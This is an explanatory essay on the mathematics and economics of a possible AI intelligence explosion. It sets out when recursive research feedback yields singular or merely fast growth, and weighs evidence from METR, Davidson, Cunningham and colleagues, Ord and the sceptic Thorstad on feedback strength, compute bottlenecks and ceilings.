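In words, infinitely many passes must fit into a finite time, and together they must carry A past every level. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AIs that do research run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years. It isn't always enough for each pass to be shorter than the last. If the passes take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first million take about 14 years, but the total time grows without limit as more passes are added.

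The size of each improvement hardly affects whether growth is singular, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, the nth pass takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to a 620-digit number in 25 months, but the growth is not singular. In the other, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular and reaches infinity after about a century, but A gains only about 415 in the first 99 years. "Singular" is therefore a poor substitute for "fast" or "dangerous".

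Doubling times can't replace generation times in this test. If each yearly pass squares A, starting from 10, the average doubling time is 3.6 months in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, although every pass still takes a year. The shrinking doubling times in the AI 2027 forecast would also lead to infinity only if the passes kept getting shorter.

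How short the delays could get depends on the feedback loop. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI system redesigning the software around a fixed model, through months for better pretraining, to decades for replacing today's chip-printing technology. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also puts the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

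A minimum generation time would turn a superexponential into a very fast exponential. Suppose each pass multiplies A by 1.5, the first pass takes a year, and each later pass takes 10% less time than the last. A then becomes infinite after ten years. If no pass can take less than a month, the passes stop getting shorter after about nine years and two months, and A then grows 130-fold a year. Ord considers a sequence like this plausible, with a plateau at the end. He also suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

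### What measured growth rates can show

Suppose a measure of AI grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, growth reaches 120% in the twelfth month and the measure rises about 310-fold over the year. It never becomes infinite, because each month's growth is finite, but anyone who knows only the power-law equation would probably conclude that it will.

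A hyperbola could have monthly growth rates of 10%, 12%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 60% at the start of six successive months and reach infinity at the start of the seventh. Its growth rate starts lower than that of the sequence that never reaches infinity. A few months of rapidly rising growth rates therefore don't show that a singularity is coming.

More data would help, but measurements over a limited range can't establish whether growth will be singular, because the condition for singular growth involves every level of A, including levels nobody has reached. Feedback might follow A^1.3 until AI is a thousand times as efficient as today, and A^0.8 from then on. Extrapolating from early measurements would then wrongly predict singular growth, and would wrongly rule it out if the two exponents came in the opposite order.

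Ord still treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against. He also recommends asking whether the exponent is changing and how far generation times could fall. If the exponent is close to 1, it would be hard to measure even which side of 1 it is on. If efficiency initially triples every year, it grows 23-fold in three years when r is 0.97 and 32-fold when r is 1.03. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by far more than those two figures do.

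### Two economic models from 2026

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) models a network of research fields and economic activities that speed one another up. The strengths of all the links form a matrix, and growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback loops, is above 1. "Explosive" here describes the shape of growth, not a threshold of 30% a year.

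With a single loop, the condition reduces to r > 1, but several loops that are too weak on their own can pass the threshold together. For example, if software and chips each improve themselves with an exponent of 0.6 and speed up each other with an exponent of 0.5, the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. The pair then accelerates, even though progress in either one alone would slow down.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build on this framework but use more cautious terms. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, explain that they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it differently. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, some mean only feedback that makes growth superexponential, and others mean only fully autonomous improvement.

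The paper's main concept is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises as AI improves even if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity at a finite date. By that definition, a millionfold improvement in a company's AI within a year might not count as one.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

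(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. In Jones's equation, the return to research is λ/β. Researchers can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as long as both rates are steady. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1, meaning that each doubling of effort eventually doubles efficiency.

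On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, a gain of roughly 15% per point. To estimate the actual gain, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. They compare this with a 16-point rise in the index since February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. This gives a gain of about 9% per point, or 48% for 4.5 points.

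The true figure for that period was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their productivity, and total research effort rises less than engineering productivity because research also needs computing power. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If AI had made engineers only 1.1 times as productive over the first eight points and then 4 times over the last eight, the recent gain would be more than 17% per point, above the threshold.

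The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year but list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. At tenfold, with research effort still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. At 1.5-fold, it would be about 40%. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore weak evidence that AI progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration, and METR's note says its authors can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

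Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially, because in practice staff and computing power keep growing. With the 48% figure, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56%. If the return is 1, this brings another 0.56% gain in efficiency, then 0.32%, and so on, bringing the total to about 2.3%. Steady growth in outside inputs would eventually produce about 2.3 times as much progress as without the loop. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback too weak to sustain itself.

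### How much depends on computing power

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues leaves out the loop in which revenue from better AI buys more chips. The network model includes such economic loops, which make acceleration easier, but checking its condition requires estimates of five more elasticities, including the effect of AI capability on economic output, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

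A shortage of computing power for experiments could also hold back research directly. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table assumes that labour and computing power start out equally important and that computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with twice the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
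|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 1.33× | 2× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 32× |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 1.46× | 266× |

A company that had only doubled its research labour could hardly tell these cases apart. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their model, labour appeared able to replace computing power fairly easily. In the other, which allowed for experiments having to grow along with the newest models, it did not.

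Training compute may impose a separate limit. If new algorithms improve capability only in larger training runs, they stop helping once a developer's computing power stops growing. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability cannot exceed a fixed ceiling without more training compute, however good the algorithms become.

### Automation can be near without an explosion

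In *Updates from METR report* (November 12, 2026), Davidson separates two conclusions that readers might draw from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The first is that AI will soon automate all AI research, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson became much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second.

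In the feedback loop, better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson sees strong new evidence for the first step, because a moderate rise in capability had brought a large increase in labour. The evidence on total effort is more mixed. Progress had sped up about twofold although the growth of computing power had not, which counts against severe bottlenecks. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, as in the first row of the table, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and Davidson always considered that version of the objection more plausible.

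For the last stage, Davidson notes that some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of effort. This suggests slightly better returns to research than Davidson had assumed. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of those returns by more, because they need another explanation for the faster progress. Davidson concludes that the evidence "still could go either way", and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

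In the research-feedback model, AI takes over the research on the same day whether β is 0.5 or 1, but three years later efficiency has grown about 3 millionfold in one case and 13-fold in the other. The two conclusions need separate evidence because even an accurate forecast of the automation date contains no information about β.

### Does a ceiling rule out an explosion?

An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense needs only a long period of accelerating growth before it reaches a ceiling. Sceptics also argue against one on the grounds that nothing grows forever, but that rules out only infinite growth.

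A hyperbola that starts at 1 and would reach infinity after two years passes 1,000 about 18 hours before the two years are up. If growth slows as the curve approaches a ceiling of one million, it still passes 1,000 at almost exactly the same time. With a ceiling of 3, the quantity could at most triple, which would hardly count as an explosion.

Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of intelligence itself, silicon chips, neural networks and training data. Some could stop progress far below the best possible intelligence, so Ord also criticises people who assume an explosion would end in near-omniscience.

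Cunningham and colleagues describe two limits that could end an acceleration early. First, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Second, AI may be good at improving only one part of the work. If training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. For this reason, they expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining part.

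Algorithmic efficiency could also accelerate while the wider economy changes much more slowly, because the feedback loop requires only the skills that matter for AI research, such as optimising code.

### Do diminishing returns rule it out?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful sceptical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions they haven't justified. One of his main reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by vastly increasing their research effort.

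Self-improving AI need not slow down just because each doubling takes more research than the last, since each doubling may also supply more researchers. In the research-feedback model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but growth still accelerates as long as λ is larger than β.

Thorstad's semiconductor figures illustrate this. Over 43 years, Moore's law implies about 21 doublings of chip performance, while research effort rose about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of performance, corresponding to a λ/β of about 5. If faster chips had supplied all the research effort that chip-making needs, the feedback would have been far above the threshold. An 18-fold fall in research productivity is therefore no evidence against an explosion, though the example doesn't show that one is likely, because chip-making also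 needs factories, money and time.

Thorstad separates relative growth, the percentage change per year, from absolute growth, the amount added per year, and notes that exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. He calculates that intelligence growing 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Yet he treats "exponential or hyperbolic growth" as a single extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Sustained growth of 2% a year would be unremarkable, and even fast exponential growth is a much weaker assumption than hyperbolic growth. A model by Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites is, by contrast, extreme. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

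Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth will last is harder to answer. An explosion requires feedback to stay strong as AI improves by several orders of magnitude, and current growth rates can't establish that. Ord's point about limited measurements supports Thorstad here, but it also means that sceptics can't use today's returns to show that an explosion is impossible. *Rebooting the Singularity* replies partly by defending a weaker version of the hypothesis, which it presents as nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support.

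### A speed-up without a change of shape

Much of the concern about an intelligence explosion is about speed, and progress can be fast without growing superexponentially. If progress with human researchers follows some curve A(t), and AI makes everything happen ten times as fast, the new curve is A(10t). A straight line stays straight and an exponential stays exponential, but each year brings a decade of progress. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a speedup could introduce many of the dangers of an explosion.

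For example, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would double every three weeks after a tenfold speed-up. The line on METR's chart would bend once, when the speed-up began, and then be straight again. Davidson expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerates further, and thinks the world couldn't cope with that. If progress became ten times as fast, governments and safety researchers who thought they had ten years to prepare would have only one year.
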